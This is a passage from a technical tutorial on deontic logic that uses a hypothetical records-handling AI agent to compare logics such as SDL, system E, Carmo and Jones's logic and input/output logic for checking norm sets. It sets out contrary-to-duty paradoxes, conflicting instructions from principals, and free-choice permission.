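James Forrester's 1984 paradox leads to a contradiction without any counterpart of N2. In it, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must murder him gently. Let m stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently".

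1. O¬m
2. m → Og
3. m
4. g → m (a gentle murder is a murder)
5. Og (from 2 and 3)
6. O(g → m) (from 4, which holds in every world)
7. Om (from 5 and 6, by K)
8. ¬O¬m (from 7, by D)

Line 8 contradicts line 1. The contradiction comes from line 7, which treats a logical consequence of something obligatory as obligatory too. The same principle produces Ross's paradox, discussed with the other unwanted consequences of SDL. The records agent's norms would raise Forrester's problem if they included "if the agent discloses a record, it must disclose it in encrypted form", since an encrypted disclosure is still a disclosure.

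One reply, associated with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, is that the paradox confuses the scope of the obligation. If Smith murders Jones, the murder ought to be gentle. The "ought" covers the manner of the act, not the act itself, so line 2 is a mistranslation. We can apply this idea to the records agent by changing the obligatory statement to "every file the agent sends out is encrypted". That statement is true if the agent sends nothing, so it doesn't imply a disclosure and is compatible with O¬d.

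This is good advice for anyone writing norms, but it only works where the writer can separate how an act is done from the act itself. It also doesn't resolve Chisholm's paradox. Sending a notice doesn't imply that a disclosure took place, so N3 has no implied disclosure that a change of scope could remove.

### Ranking worlds from better to worse

SDL divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones. A leak followed by a notice and a leak followed by silence are both non-ideal, and SDL cannot express that one is worse. Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1973 developed logics that rank worlds instead. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2024) describes several of these logics, the weakest of which is Lennart Åqvist's system E.

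A model for system E has worlds and an assignment, as in SDL, but the relation between worlds is now ⪰, read "at least as good as". The truth condition for conditional obligation is:

- O(q/p) is true if and only if q is true at all the best worlds where p is true.

A p-world is "best" under the max rule if no other p-world is strictly better, and under the opt rule if it is at least as good as every p-world. The two rules can differ only when the ranking leaves some worlds incomparable. An unconditional obligation Op is short for O(p/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so Op is true when p holds at the best worlds overall. Conditional permission P(q/p) is defined as ¬O(¬q/p).

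Three worlds are enough for the records agent:

| World | d (discloses a record) | n (sends a notice) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | false | false | best |
| v | true | true | middle |
| w | true | false | worst |

Suppose w is the actual world, so the agent has leaked a record and said nothing. The norms now take the form O¬d, O(¬n/¬d) and O(n/d), and we can check each of them at w:

- N1, O¬d: the best world overall is u, where the agent discloses nothing. True.
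- N2, O(¬n/¬d): the only world without a disclosure is u, where the agent sends no notice. True.
- N3, O(n/d): the worlds with a disclosure are v and w. The better one is v, where the agent sends a notice. True.

In system E the same ranking applies from every world, so a conditional obligation that is true at one world is true at all of them. The three norms are therefore true at w, where the fact d is also true, so the norms and the violation are consistent. The pragmatic oddity doesn't arise either, because the best world overall, u, contains no notice.

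Small changes to the ranking show that none of the norms follows from the others, even with d given. If w ranks above v, only N3 is false. If v ranks above u, only N1 is false. To make only N2 false, we add a fourth world in which the agent sends a notice without having disclosed anything, and rank it above u. A model finder looks for countermodels like these when it tests for redundancy.

Forrester's paradox also disappears. Let c stand for "the agent discloses a record in encrypted form". O(c/d) implies O(d/d), which holds in system E anyway and only means that the best worlds with a disclosure are worlds with a disclosure. It doesn't conflict with O¬d, which is about the best worlds overall. A list of derived obligations will contain many such formulas, and its readers should not take O(d/d) as an instruction to disclose.

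All this assumes that there is a best p-world. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (Goble, 2003) works with rankings that may have no best world, which leaves room for conflicting obligations. For checking, the absence of a best world matters mainly because it can make a norm vacuous, so it belongs with the vacuity tests.

### What the agent must do after the leak

System E gives up factual detachment, the inference from d and O(n/d) to On. At w the agent has disclosed a record and O(n/d) is true, but On is false because the best world in the overall ranking contains no notice. O¬n is true instead, and it follows from O¬d and O(¬n/¬d) by deontic detachment, which System E keeps. Software that checked only the agent's unconditional obligations would therefore report, after a leak, that the agent must not notify the customer.

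A simple remedy is to put the known facts into the condition. Someone who wants to know what the agent must do after a leak should check O(n/d) rather than On. A ranking allows exceptions, so O(n/d) can be true while O(n/d ∧ h) is false, where h means that the police have asked the company to wait. The condition therefore has to include every relevant fact.

It also isn't obvious which facts should count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Judith DeCew that a condition must be settled, not merely true, before we detach an obligation from it. Suppose the agent is going to leak a record at noon but could still refrain. At eleven it must keep the record private, and it would be wrong to conclude that it must send a breach notice.

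System E expresses that p is settled as □p, which means that p is true at every world in the model. Together, □d and O(n/d) yield On, since the worlds with a disclosure are then all the worlds. But O¬d then can't be true as long as there is a best world. We obtain the duty to notify only by deleting the duty that the agent broke, and a company that audits its agents needs to keep track of both duties.

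### Carmo and Jones's logic

José Carmo and Andrew Jones have worked since 1997 on a logic in which both duties survive. It also has a two-place operator O(q/p), which they read as "in any context where p is fixed, q is obligatory, if possible". The new idea is to distinguish two senses in which something can be settled. A statement is actually fixed if it can no longer be false given, among other things, what the agents have decided to do. It is fixed in the stronger sense if it would be true whatever they decided. Each sense comes with its own notion of possibility and its own kind of obligation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two rules of detachment:

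- If O(q/p) holds, p is actually fixed, and q and ¬q are both still actually possible, then q is actually obligatory.
- If O(q/p) holds, p is fixed whatever the agents decide, and q and ¬q are both possible in the wider sense, then q is ideally obligatory.

The requirement that both q and ¬q be possible excludes duties about matters already settled. After the leak but before the 72 hours have passed, the disclosure is actually fixed, but the records agent can still send the notice or not. By the first rule, sending it is actually obligatory. But the leak was avoidable, and it remains ideally obligatory that the agent neither disclose a record nor send a notice. These two obligations don't contradict each other because they use different operators. The logic can also express the violation, by combining the ideal obligation not to disclose with the fact d.

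Carmo and Jones set out nine requirements for a solution, including consistency, logical independence of the norms and the absence of the pragmatic oddity. According to the encyclopedia, their logic meets these requirements but has two problems. First, "ought" doesn't seem to be ambiguous between an actual and an ideal sense, and the two duties look like ordinary duties that apply at different times. Second, the logic makes duties too easy to escape. If deciding to leak a record is enough to make the leak actually fixed, the agent's actual duty is already to send the notice, and its duty to keep the record private has become merely ideal, even though the agent could still change its mind.

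This second complaint is serious for AI agents, which often produce a plan before they act. A norm checker can avoid the problem by treating only the completed actions in the agent's log as fixed and ignoring planned ones. But doing so concedes much of the first complaint, because the distinction between actual and ideal obligations then follows the order of events.

### Kjos-Hanssen's objection

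A more technical objection concerns the rules that determine what is obligatory in a context. In Carmo and Jones's semantics, a context is a set of worlds, and a function called ob assigns to each context the propositions that are obligatory in it. The function must satisfy several numbered conditions, three of which matter here:

- 5(b): if two propositions are true at the same worlds of a context, then either both are obligatory in it or neither is.
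- 5(d): if q is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either q holds within the old context or the situation lies outside that context.
- 5(e): if q is obligatory in a context, it remains obligatory in every narrower context in which it is still possible.

Together, the conditions make unrelated acts obligatory after any violation, though each sounds plausible on its own. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen proved this in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2020), which first appeared in a journal in 2017. To apply the proof to the records agent, let b stand for "the agent deletes its logs", and suppose that all four combinations of d and b are possible.

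1. In the context of all worlds, ¬d is obligatory (N1).
2. In the narrower context where ¬d ∨ ¬b is true, ¬d is still obligatory (by 5(e)).
3. In the context of all worlds, ¬d ∨ b is obligatory (by 5(d), since the worlds outside the narrower context are those where d and b are both true).
4. In the context where d is true, ¬d ∨ b is obligatory (by 5(e)).
5. In the context where d is true, b is obligatory (by 5(b), since ¬d ∨ b and b are true at the same worlds there).

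So an agent that has leaked a record must delete its logs, although no norm mentions logs. The same argument with ¬b shows that it must also keep them. Replacing b with n shows that N1 implies both N3 and the opposite norm, O(¬n/d). N3 is therefore redundant, which is the same flaw the third translation had in SDL, even though this logic was designed to avoid it.

*Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen 2016), a term paper written in 1996, made an earlier version of the objection, arguing that 5(e) may conflict with Carmo and Jones's other conditions. In 2002 Carmo and Jones replied that the problem was 5(c), which combines two obligations in a context into one, and they restricted it to obligations that can be fulfilled together. The restriction blocks the 1996 argument but not the five steps above, which never use 5(c). Carmo and Jones noticed that 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) might cause problems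 together but kept all three in the system they published in 2013.

Kjos-Hanssen suggests that 5(d) and 5(e) come from two different ideas of obligation. Both ideas start from a function that selects the ideal worlds of each context. The first counts a proposition as obligatory if it is true at all the ideal worlds, which makes 5(d) reasonable but 5(e) too strong. The second requires an obligatory proposition to pick out exactly the context's ideal worlds, which fits 5(e) but makes 5(d) unreasonable. The first idea is close to system E, where the best p-worlds correspond to the ideal worlds in a context.

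Carmo and Jones published a revised system in 2022, but a weaker form of the problem remains. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) argues this from 5(b), 5(e) and a further condition, 5(f), which says that a proposition obligatory in two contexts is also obligatory in their union. Suppose James takes an exam with grades from A down to F. If his grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. By 5(b), "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts, so by 5(f) it is obligatory when the grade is anything from A to D. Now suppose James cannot get an A. "A or C" is still possible, so by 5(e) it is still obligatory. Since C is the only way left to satisfy it, 5(b) implies that he ought to get a C, even though he could get a B.

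A company could easily write norms with this structure. If the agent notifies the customer on the first or second day, it should do so on the first; if it has not done so by the end of the second day, it should do so on the third rather than never. Condition 5(e) keeps "the first or third day" obligatory even after the agent has missed the first day, so the agent would then have a duty to wait until the third. The ranking approach avoids this result, because the best remaining option is the second day. "The first or third day" was obligatory only because it included the first, so there is no reason to keep that obligation once the first day has passed.

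Kjos-Hanssen also classifies every finite model of the 1997 system, with 5(c) in its original form, and checks the mathematics in the proof assistant Lean. In each model, either nothing is obligatory, or no world is to be avoided, or there is a single forbidden world and the only duty is to avoid it. N1 could hold in such a model only if at most one world contained a disclosure, but the records agent needs two, one with a notice and one without. A model finder using this system would therefore find no model of the agent's norms, even though they are sensible.

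These results matter in practice because people use the logic. According to a University of Hawaii page on the dispute, Benzmüller and colleagues implemented it in Isabelle in 2018. Farjami and colleagues also included it in their translation experiment. Proofs are also easier to complete in a logic that proves too much. Before relying on an implementation, a user should find out which of the conditions it includes, then try to use it to prove O(b/d) from N1 for some unrelated b. If the proof succeeds, the implementation's positive answers about contrary-to-duty norms are worthless.

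System E passes that test because we can rank a world where the agent leaks a record but keeps its logs above any world where it leaks a record and deletes its logs. It is the safer of the two for checking a norm set before deployment, provided that the facts go into the condition. It is also one of the logics that Benzmüller and colleagues encoded in Isabelle/HOL.

### Exceptions, constraints and time

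Some solutions weaken the conditional itself. Daniel Bonevac's proposal, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a conditional that holds in normal circumstances but yields to contrary information. After the leak, factual detachment takes precedence, so we can conclude On but no longer O¬n. The encyclopedia objects that this blurs the difference between violating a duty and cancelling it. A compliance report needs to distinguish a police request, which cancels the agent's duty to notify without anyone doing wrong, from a leak, where the agent has broken a duty of privacy that still holds.

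In answer set programming (ASP), a program consists of rules and constraints, and a solver searches for the situations they allow. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) proposes turning each obligation into a constraint that rules out situations where the agent breaks it, instead of drawing conclusions from obligations. Other information can override the constraint. This avoids Chisholm's paradox because neither detachment step takes place. The drawback for a norm checker is that users often want to know which obligations follow from the norms, for instance to see whether a new rule adds anything.

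Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025) keep an ordinary one-place "ought" and change the "if". Their conditional has three truth values, and its condition restricts which worlds the "ought" covers. As with conditional obligation, what ought to happen after a leak depends only on worlds with a leak.

Another solution, which suits the records agent, is to attach times to obligations. Before the leak, the agent must keep the record private and send no notice; afterwards, it must send one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combining conditional obligation with times keeps Chisholm's sentences consistent and independent. SLEEC's "otherwise" is similar, since the fallback begins only when the first deadline has passed. But some contrary-to-duty norms apply at the same time as the duty they back up. Suppose an agent must not store card numbers, but if it does, it must keep them encrypted.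 Both norms apply for as long as the numbers are on the disk, so times can't separate them. They can instead be separated by ranking the outcomes, with no storage best, encrypted storage second and plain-text storage worst.

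## Handle conflicting obligations and unwanted consequences

In SDL, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. This rule, which we'll call inheritance, comes from Necessitation and K. Forrester's paradox relied on it, but it also causes trouble when nobody has broken a norm.

### Ross's paradox and the Good Samaritan

In the 1940s the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out an odd result of inheritance. Suppose an agent must mail a report to the regulator. Let m stand for "the agent mails the report" and b for "the agent burns the report".

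1. Om
2. m → (m ∨ b) (a tautology)
3. O(m → (m ∨ b)) (from 2, by Necessitation)
4. O(m ∨ b) (from 1 and 3, by K)

An agent that burns the report fulfils the obligation in line 4, although burning it makes the original duty impossible to fulfil.

The Good Samaritan paradox starts from the sentence "Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed." If we write this as O(h ∧ r), with h for the help and r for the robbery, inheritance yields Or, so it ought to be that someone has robbed Smith. The same problem arises for the records agent if its policy includes "the agent must notify the customer whose record it has disclosed" and a translator writes this as O(n ∧ d). Inheritance yields Od, which contradicts N1 (O¬d) by axiom D. The checker then reports a conflict that is not in the English policy.

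One defence of inheritance is that O(m ∨ b) is true but uninformative. The original duty Om still stands, so an agent that burns the report has violated a norm even if it fulfils O(m ∨ b). Denying O(m ∨ b) would be worse. Since Pp means ¬O¬p, the denial is equivalent to P(¬m ∧ ¬b), which permits the agent to neither mail nor burn the report. An agent that must mail the report has no such permission.

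Another reason for norm checkers to keep the inheritance rule is that, without it, a ban on disclosure would not extend to any particular way of disclosing. If emailing a record to an outsider is always a disclosure, then not disclosing implies not emailing, so the rule lets us derive O¬e (emailing is forbidden) from O¬d (disclosure is forbidden).

The objection to the rule is that the reason for the original obligation may not support every way of satisfying the derived one. The regulator's need for the report is a reason to mail it, not to burn it. If mailing becomes impossible, O(m ∨ b) alone recommends burning, just as "A or C" recommended a C to the student in Kjos-Hanssen's exam example. In ordinary English, "mail it or burn it" also suggests that the agent may choose, which raises a separate problem about permission.

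Ross's result is harmless for a consistency check or a query about a specific conclusion. It does damage when software gives an agent the derived obligations as instructions, or scores the agent by how many it fulfils, because burning the report then fulfils one of them. It can also mislead a redundancy check. A company might write "mail the report or burn it" to mean that the agent should burn any report it fails to mail. The formula O(m ∨ b) is redundant given Om, but the intended fallback, O(b/¬m), is not. The Good Samaritan problem also needs a better translation, one that puts the wrong in the condition by using O(n/d) instead of O(n ∧ d). In both cases, correcting the formula is easier than giving up inheritance.

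### When two principals disagree

Some conflicts are in the norms themselves, and no translation will remove them. Suppose the company's auditor tells the records agent to keep the log of its actions, and the privacy officer tells it to delete the log because it contains customers' names. Both are principals, meaning people whose instructions the agent must follow. Let k stand for "the agent keeps the log", so that deleting it is ¬k. SDL turns this disagreement into a duty to disclose customer records:

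1. Ok (the auditor's instruction)
2. O¬k (the privacy officer's instruction)
3. ¬O¬k (from 1, by D)
4. O¬k ∨ Od (from 2)
5. Od (from 3 and 4)

Any other statement could take the place of d. Benzmüller and colleagues encountered this problem when they encoded their data-protection norms in SDL and added a case of unlawful processing. Together, the norms and the case implied every obligation, including the obligation to "kill the boss", their example of an unwelcome one.

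As with Chisholm's paradox, giving up D removes the contradiction but still leaves everything obligatory, a result known as explosion. SDL also has a rule of aggregation, by which Op and Oq yield O(p ∧ q), so the two instructions give O(k ∧ ¬k). A contradiction implies everything, including d, so inheritance again gives Od. A logic that tolerates conflicts has to restrict aggregation or inheritance, or avoid applying all the norms at once.

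Finding a contradiction before deployment is useful because the company learns that someone must change a norm. Until someone does, every other check is useless, because the two instructions together imply every other norm. The checker would report N1 as redundant and answer yes to any question about whether the agent must do something. Two departments may take weeks to settle their disagreement, and principals can also issue conflicting instructions while the agent is running. Some philosophers add that a conflict can be real and lasting. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man ought to join the French resistance and also ought to stay with his elderly mother, and both duties remain even though he cannot fulfil both.

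So we want a logic in which Ok and O¬k can both stand, N1 still holds and Od does not follow.

### Giving up aggregation

Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic drops aggregation and keeps inheritance. It is a non-normal logic, which here means that it lacks axiom K. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, set out its semantics. Instead of a single set of ideal worlds, each world w has a collection N(w) of sets of worlds, and Op is true at w if the set of all p-worlds belongs to that collection. There are two conditions:

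- The empty set never belongs to N(w), so no contradiction is obligatory.
- If a set belongs to N(w), every larger set does too, which gives inheritance.

Nothing requires the overlap of two sets in N(w) to belong to it as well, so aggregation fails.

We can model the dispute over the log with four worlds, one for each combination of k and d. Let N(w) contain the set of k-worlds, the set of ¬k-worlds, the set of ¬d-worlds and every set that includes one of these. Then Ok, O¬k and O¬d are all true at w. Od is false, because every set in N(w) includes a world without a disclosure and the set of d-worlds does not. The logic can therefore represent the conflict over the log without changing the other norms.

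A plain consistency check now passes, so a separate check is needed for statements that are both obligatory and forbidden. Even this check misses some conflicts. Suppose the agent must finish three jobs within an hour and has time for any two but not all three. Without aggregation, no statement is both obligatory and forbidden, although the agent cannot fulfil all its duties.

The logic also fails to support some inferences that a company would expect. If the agent must store the log on the company's server or in the archive, and must not store it on the server, it should follow that the agent must store it in the archive. The logic can't derive this because the step combines two obligations. For the same reason, it can't derive O¬n from N1 and O(¬d → ¬n). Ross's paradox and the Good Samaritan paradox remain, since both require only inheritance.

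### Applying only norms that fit together

Input/output logic keeps aggregation but limits which norms contribute to it. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from the view that norms are neither true nor false. A norm is therefore not a formula but a pair (a, x), where a is the condition and x is what the norm requires. In their simplest system, the obligations that a norm set G produces from a set of facts A come from three steps:

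1. Add to A everything that follows from it.
2. Collect x from every pair (a, x) whose condition a is now among the facts.
3. Add everything that follows from the collected requirements.

They write this as out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where Cn adds all the logical consequences of a set. Facts don't automatically become obligations, so an agent that has disclosed a record does not thereby have a duty to disclose it. Step 3 amounts to aggregation and inheritance, so Ross's paradox remains, and conflicting instructions still cause explosion.

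To prevent the explosion, Makinson and van der Torre add a constraint that they had worked out in *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001). We look for the maximal subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with the facts. "Maximal" means that adding any of the remaining norms would destroy the consistency. With ⊤ for a condition that always holds, the norms in the example are (⊤, k), (⊤, ¬k) and (⊤, ¬d), and there are two maximal subsets:

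| Maximal subset | What it makes obligatory |
|---|---|
| (⊤, k) and (⊤, ¬d) | k, ¬d and their consequences |
| (⊤, ¬k) and (⊤, ¬d) | ¬k, ¬d and their consequences |

The cautious output contains what is obligatory on every row. It includes ¬d but neither k nor ¬k, so the agent must protect its customers' records and has no settled duty about the log. The bold output contains whatever is obligatory on at least one row, namely k, ¬k, ¬d and their consequences. It does not contain k ∧ ¬k, and its members should not be combined, because that would cause the explosion again. A third option is to choose one row.

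These subsets also show which norms conflict, since any norm missing from one of them is part of a conflict with other norms or with the facts. The three jobs that do not fit into an hour give three maximal subsets of two jobs each, so this method detects the conflict that Chellas's logic missed.

But the result depends on how people divide their norms into sentences. Suppose the privacy officer had issued a single instruction, "delete the log and don't disclose records", which becomes (⊤, ¬k ∧ ¬d), and that no other norm covered disclosure. One maximal subset would then contain only the auditor's instruction, so the cautious output would no longer include ¬d, and customers would lose that protection even though the conflict was only about the log.

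Facts can have the same effect. If the norm "the agent must neither disclose records nor sell them" is written as one pair, it becomes inconsistent with the facts once the agent has disclosed a record. The constraint then removes the whole norm, including the ban on selling records. Makinson and van der Torre raise both difficulties, with an example about a cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog. Splitting every "and" into separate norms beforehand would help in these cases. They remark that this "looks suspiciously like hacking", but it would still be a sensible rule for anyone writing norms for this logic.

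They also question whether the method should always remove a norm that conflicts with the facts. Removal makes sense if the agent can't undo the situation. If the agent can undo it, the norm may be the reason to do so. For example, an agent that has stored card numbers against the rules can still delete them, but if the method removes the broken norm, it no longer gives the agent an obligation to delete them.

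The number of subsets can also grow quickly. Ten independent conflicts like the one about the log produce 1,024 maximal subsets, although software may not need to list them all to answer a particular question.

Benzmüller and colleagues implemented the simplest system, without the constraint, in Isabelle/HOL and used it for their data-protection queries. They call the implementation an approximation because it draws each conclusion from at most three collected requirements, while the definition sets no limit. Farjami (2020), in *Discursive Input/Output Logic*, embeds two stronger input/output systems in Isabelle/HOL and also develops a variant without aggregation. Such a variant would output both the instruction to keep the log and the instruction to delete it, but not their conjunction.

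### Letting one norm defeat another

Lawyers usually resolve a conflict by deciding which norm takes priority. A more specific norm may prevail over a general one, a later norm over an earlier one, or a higher authority over a lower one. Logics that allow this are called defeasible, because a conclusion holds only until something defeats it. If the company ranks the auditor above the privacy officer, Ok defeats O¬k and the agent keeps the log, which is the first row of the table above. N1 is unaffected. Writing an exception such as "delete the log unless the auditor has asked for it" has the same effect.

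Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use specificity and recency for an agent whose user keeps changing her instructions. Karli first says, "Do not share my medical records," and later allows the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions. By default, the agent may not share anything. A permission lifts the ban unless one of two things defeats it:

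- Karli later states a prohibition that covers everything the permission covers.
- Karli has stated, at any time, a prohibition that covers the act in question but does not cover everything the permission covers.

The permission for her husband survives both tests because it is narrower than the ban and came later. If Karli had given the permission first and then banned all sharing, her husband would get nothing. Lawyers often presume instead that a later general rule leaves an earlier specific one in place. For medical data it is reasonable to err on the side of not sharing, but a company shouldn't assume that its own norms work this way.

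The calculus cannot fully represent the dispute over the log. It treats an obligation as only a permission, because it checks plans the agent has already formed and does not make the agent act. If we enter the instructions as "must keep" and "must delete", they become two permissions, and the calculus detects no conflict. If we enter the second as "must not keep", the later instruction takes precedence. Specificity can't decide between them, since both concern the same log. The calculus also handles only one person's norms at a time, so we would have to treat the auditor and the privacy officer as a single speaker who changed their mind.

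Olson and colleagues built the calculus into a dialogue agent called SocialBot and tested it on 1,536 synthetic conversations covering the types of norm conflict they distinguish. In one conversation, Plato tells the agent not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then allows it to share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say." SocialBot answered every case correctly, which is good evidence that the program implements the rules, at least for the single act of sharing preferences. The researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, so the test doesn't show that users would want these rules.

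Priorities can also hide a conflict from the people who could resolve it. If the auditor always prevails, the privacy officer may never learn that the agent ignores an instruction. A norm checker that uses priorities should therefore list every norm that another norm defeats and the circumstances in which this happens.

### Constraints in answer set programming

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* treats obligations as constraints that rule out situations, as we saw with Chisholm's paradox. The auditor's instruction rules out every situation in which the agent does not keep the log, and the privacy officer's instruction rules out every situation in which it does. This leaves no situation for the solver to return. To get an answer, the programmer has to make each instruction an exception to the other. The paper does this for Sartre's dilemma and obtains two situations, one in which the young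 man joins the resistance and one in which he stays at home. Applied to the log, the same pattern gives one situation in which the agent keeps the log and one in which the agent deletes it, with N1 in force in both. These match the two rows of the input/output table.

The method runs on an existing solver, s(CASP). In one example, someone borrows a friend's car and must return it by noon, but he falls ill at eight and returns it at two in the afternoon. The solver accepts this, and its explanation includes both the missed deadline and the illness that excuses it. But only excuses listed in the program count. If he returned the car late without one, the solver would find no possible situation, which is also the result for contradictory norms. A norm checker needs to distinguish these cases so that a person's violation isn't mistaken for a fault in the norms.

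The translation also removes a distinction that mattered for contrary-to-duty norms. O(p → q) and p → Oq both become a constraint against situations with p and without q, although, according to the paper, they differ in which world we evaluate p in. The input language is also limited to if-then rules with a single conclusion, and no operator may occur inside another.

The paper argues that Ross's paradox is not a real paradox, because nobody who represents facts about mailing would have grounds for adding "or burns it". This argument is inadequate because the paper's proof that K holds treats a statement as obligatory if it is true in every situation the constraints allow. That makes "mail it or burn it" obligatory whenever "mail it" is. The treatment of the Good Samaritan has a similar gap, because the paper's translation of O(h ∧ r) includes a constraint that rules out every situation without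 a robbery, which is close to the conclusion we wanted to avoid. The paper's conditional version, "if someone has robbed Smith, Jones ought to help him", works for the same reason that O(n/d) does.

### Weighing violations when the agent is unsure

Engesser and Ciabattoni's own proposal starts from Chellas's logic and restricts what can be obligatory. In their lightweight deontic logic, O and F apply only to basic statements or to other norms, never to combinations with "and" or "or". Ross's conclusion, O(m ∨ b), is therefore not a formula of the language. Neither is O(h ∧ r), so the writer has to put Smith's robbery into a condition. From a conditional norm O(q/p) and the fact p, one can infer Oq. System E does not allow this inference, which is called factual detachment.

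Ok and Fk can both be true in this logic, and nothing else follows from the pair. To choose between them, the agent adds up the weights of the norms that each decision would violate. If the auditor's instruction has weight 3 and the privacy officer's has weight 2, keeping the log violates a norm of weight 2 and deleting it violates one of weight 3, so the agent keeps it. Unlike a priority rule, this method still counts the privacy officer's instruction as violated. But enough minor norms can together outweigh an important one. Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that someone has to choose the weights to fit the intended priorities.

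The second addition is belief. Let i stand for "an investigation is open", and compare two norms for the log:

- Keep the log if you believe that i.
- Keep the log if you consider i possible.

An agent with no information about an investigation has a duty to keep the log under the second norm but not under the first. If a norm depends on the facts themselves, an uncertain agent assumes the worst case. In one of the paper's examples, a car should move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car does not know whether a cyclist is there. Staying violates the norm with weight 1, but moving could violate the norm with weight 2, so the car stays, even though moving would be better if the lane is empty.

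This mismatch disappears if every norm depends on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are accurate. Software can then translate the decision into a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which a solver looks for the true/false assignment that minimizes the total weight of violated optional conditions. However, an agent can also avoid false beliefs by never checking the facts. If the duty to send a breach notice depends on believing that there has been a leak, an agent that never checks for leaks complies. Article 20 of the EU AI Act closes this gap by including providers who merely have reason to consider that their system does not conform.

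The restriction to basic statements also limits what the logic can infer. From Fd and the fact that every email to an outsider is a disclosure, it does not infer Fe, so the company must write that prohibition separately. If an audit rule requires the email, Oe and Fd conflict, but checking for a statement that is both obligatory and forbidden would miss this. A better test uses the weights. If the facts are known and the list of possible decisions excludes emailing without disclosing, every decision violates a norm, so the lowest total cost is above zero. The same test would catch the three jobs that don't fit into an hour. It is only a possibility for now, because Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation to MaxSAT or measured how it performs on large norm sets.

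### Choosing a logic

A check before deployment can sensibly start with a logic that treats conflicts as contradictions, such as SDL for unconditional norms or system E for conditional ones. If the check fails, the maximal subsets of input/output logic can show which norms are involved and what remains undisputed. Priorities and weights are for conflicts that the company has examined and decided to accept.

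The table compares the logics on these problems and on how hard it is to decide whether a set of formulas is satisfiable. NP-complete problems are as hard as satisfiability in propositional logic, which solvers often handle well in practice. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder. A dash means that none of the works discussed above gives a result for that logic.

| Logic | Ross and Good Samaritan | Conflicting instructions | Duties after a violation | Complexity | Tools |
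|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDL | Both arise | Contradiction, then explosion | Contradiction or redundant norms | PSPACE-complete | Isabelle/HOL, Nitpick, Hyper |
| System E | Ross arises; a condition avoids the Good Samaritan | Explosion | Handled, if the facts go into the condition | – | Isabelle/HOL, Nitpick |
| Chellas's minimal logic | Both arise | Both recorded, no explosion | Chisholm's norms are consistent; Forrester's produce a false conflict | – | – |
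| Input/output logic with constraints | Ross arises; a condition avoids the Good Samaritan | Cautious and bold outputs | Handled, but the broken norm drops out | – | Isabelle/HOL for versions without constraints |
| Defeasible calculus for changing norms | Neither arises | Specificity and recency decide, for one person's norms | Not covered | – | SocialBot |
| Constraints in ASP | Ross arises if we read obligations off the allowed situations; a condition avoids the Good Samaritan | No situation, or one for each way out | Handled, if the program lists the exception | – | s(CASP) |
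| Lightweight deontic logic | Neither is expressible | Both recorded, weights decide | Handled | NP-complete; with beliefs, PSPACE-complete is a conjecture | None yet; translation to MaxSAT planned |

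## Handle permissions

Suppose the records agent's policy contains the sentence "The agent may read or delete the file." Most people would conclude that the agent may do either. This conclusion doesn't follow in SDL. Let r stand for "the agent reads the file" and x for "the agent deletes the file". P(r ∨ x) is true if at least one ideal world contains a reading or a deletion. One ideal world with a reading is enough, so P(r ∨ x) can be true while Px is false.

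Logicians call this mismatch the free choice paradox. Von Wright discussed it in 1968 and Hans Kamp in 1973.

### Adding the missing principle

Adding the axiom P(p ∨ q) → Pp ∧ Pq, the obvious remedy, makes permission to read a file imply permission to do anything. Let s stand for "the agent sells the file".

1. Pr (the agent may read the file)
2. r → (r ∨ s) (a tautology)
3. P(r ∨ s) (from 1 and 2, by inheritance)
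4. Pr ∧ Ps (from 3, by the new axiom)
5. Ps (from 4)

Line 3 uses inheritance for permissions, which already holds in SDL. If r ∨ s were forbidden, r would be forbidden too, which would contradict line 1.

The new axiom even makes SDL inconsistent. Necessitation gives O⊤, where ⊤ is a tautology, and D then gives P⊤. The same steps then make everything permitted, including the contradiction ¬⊤. But P¬⊤ means ¬O⊤, which contradicts O⊤. A prover using this axiom could therefore prove anything, even with no norms entered.

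### Three replies

The pragmatic reply keeps SDL as it is. On this view, "or" has its usual logical meaning, and readers infer the free choice from what a cooperative speaker would say. A manager who wanted to allow only reading would not have mentioned deletion. This inference isn't valid in SDL, so whoever encodes the rule has to write the permission as Pr ∧ Px. Existing provers still work, but translating "or" as ∨ produces a rule that permits less than the policy does.

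The semantic reply changes the meaning of "or" or "may" so that P(r ∨ x) implies both permissions. The formula can then stay close to the English, but the logic must give up some step in the derivation above, usually the one from Pr to P(r ∨ s). There are independent reasons to dislike that step, which is the permission version of Ross's paradox. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives the example that if a child may eat an apple, it should not follow that the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol. However, standard tools assume the classical "or", so someone has to encode the new logic before using them.

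A third reply introduces a separate operator for the kind of permission that offers a choice. Shi describes a version that Johan van Benthem studied in 1979. Let g stand for "every norm is met". In the ordinary sense, p is permitted if p and g can be true together. The separate operator, written Pₛp, means that p guarantees g, so every way of doing p is acceptable. Free choice holds for this operator, because if every world where the agent reads or deletes the file meets all the norms, then so does every world where it deletes the file. Permission to sell the file no longer follows from permission to read it.

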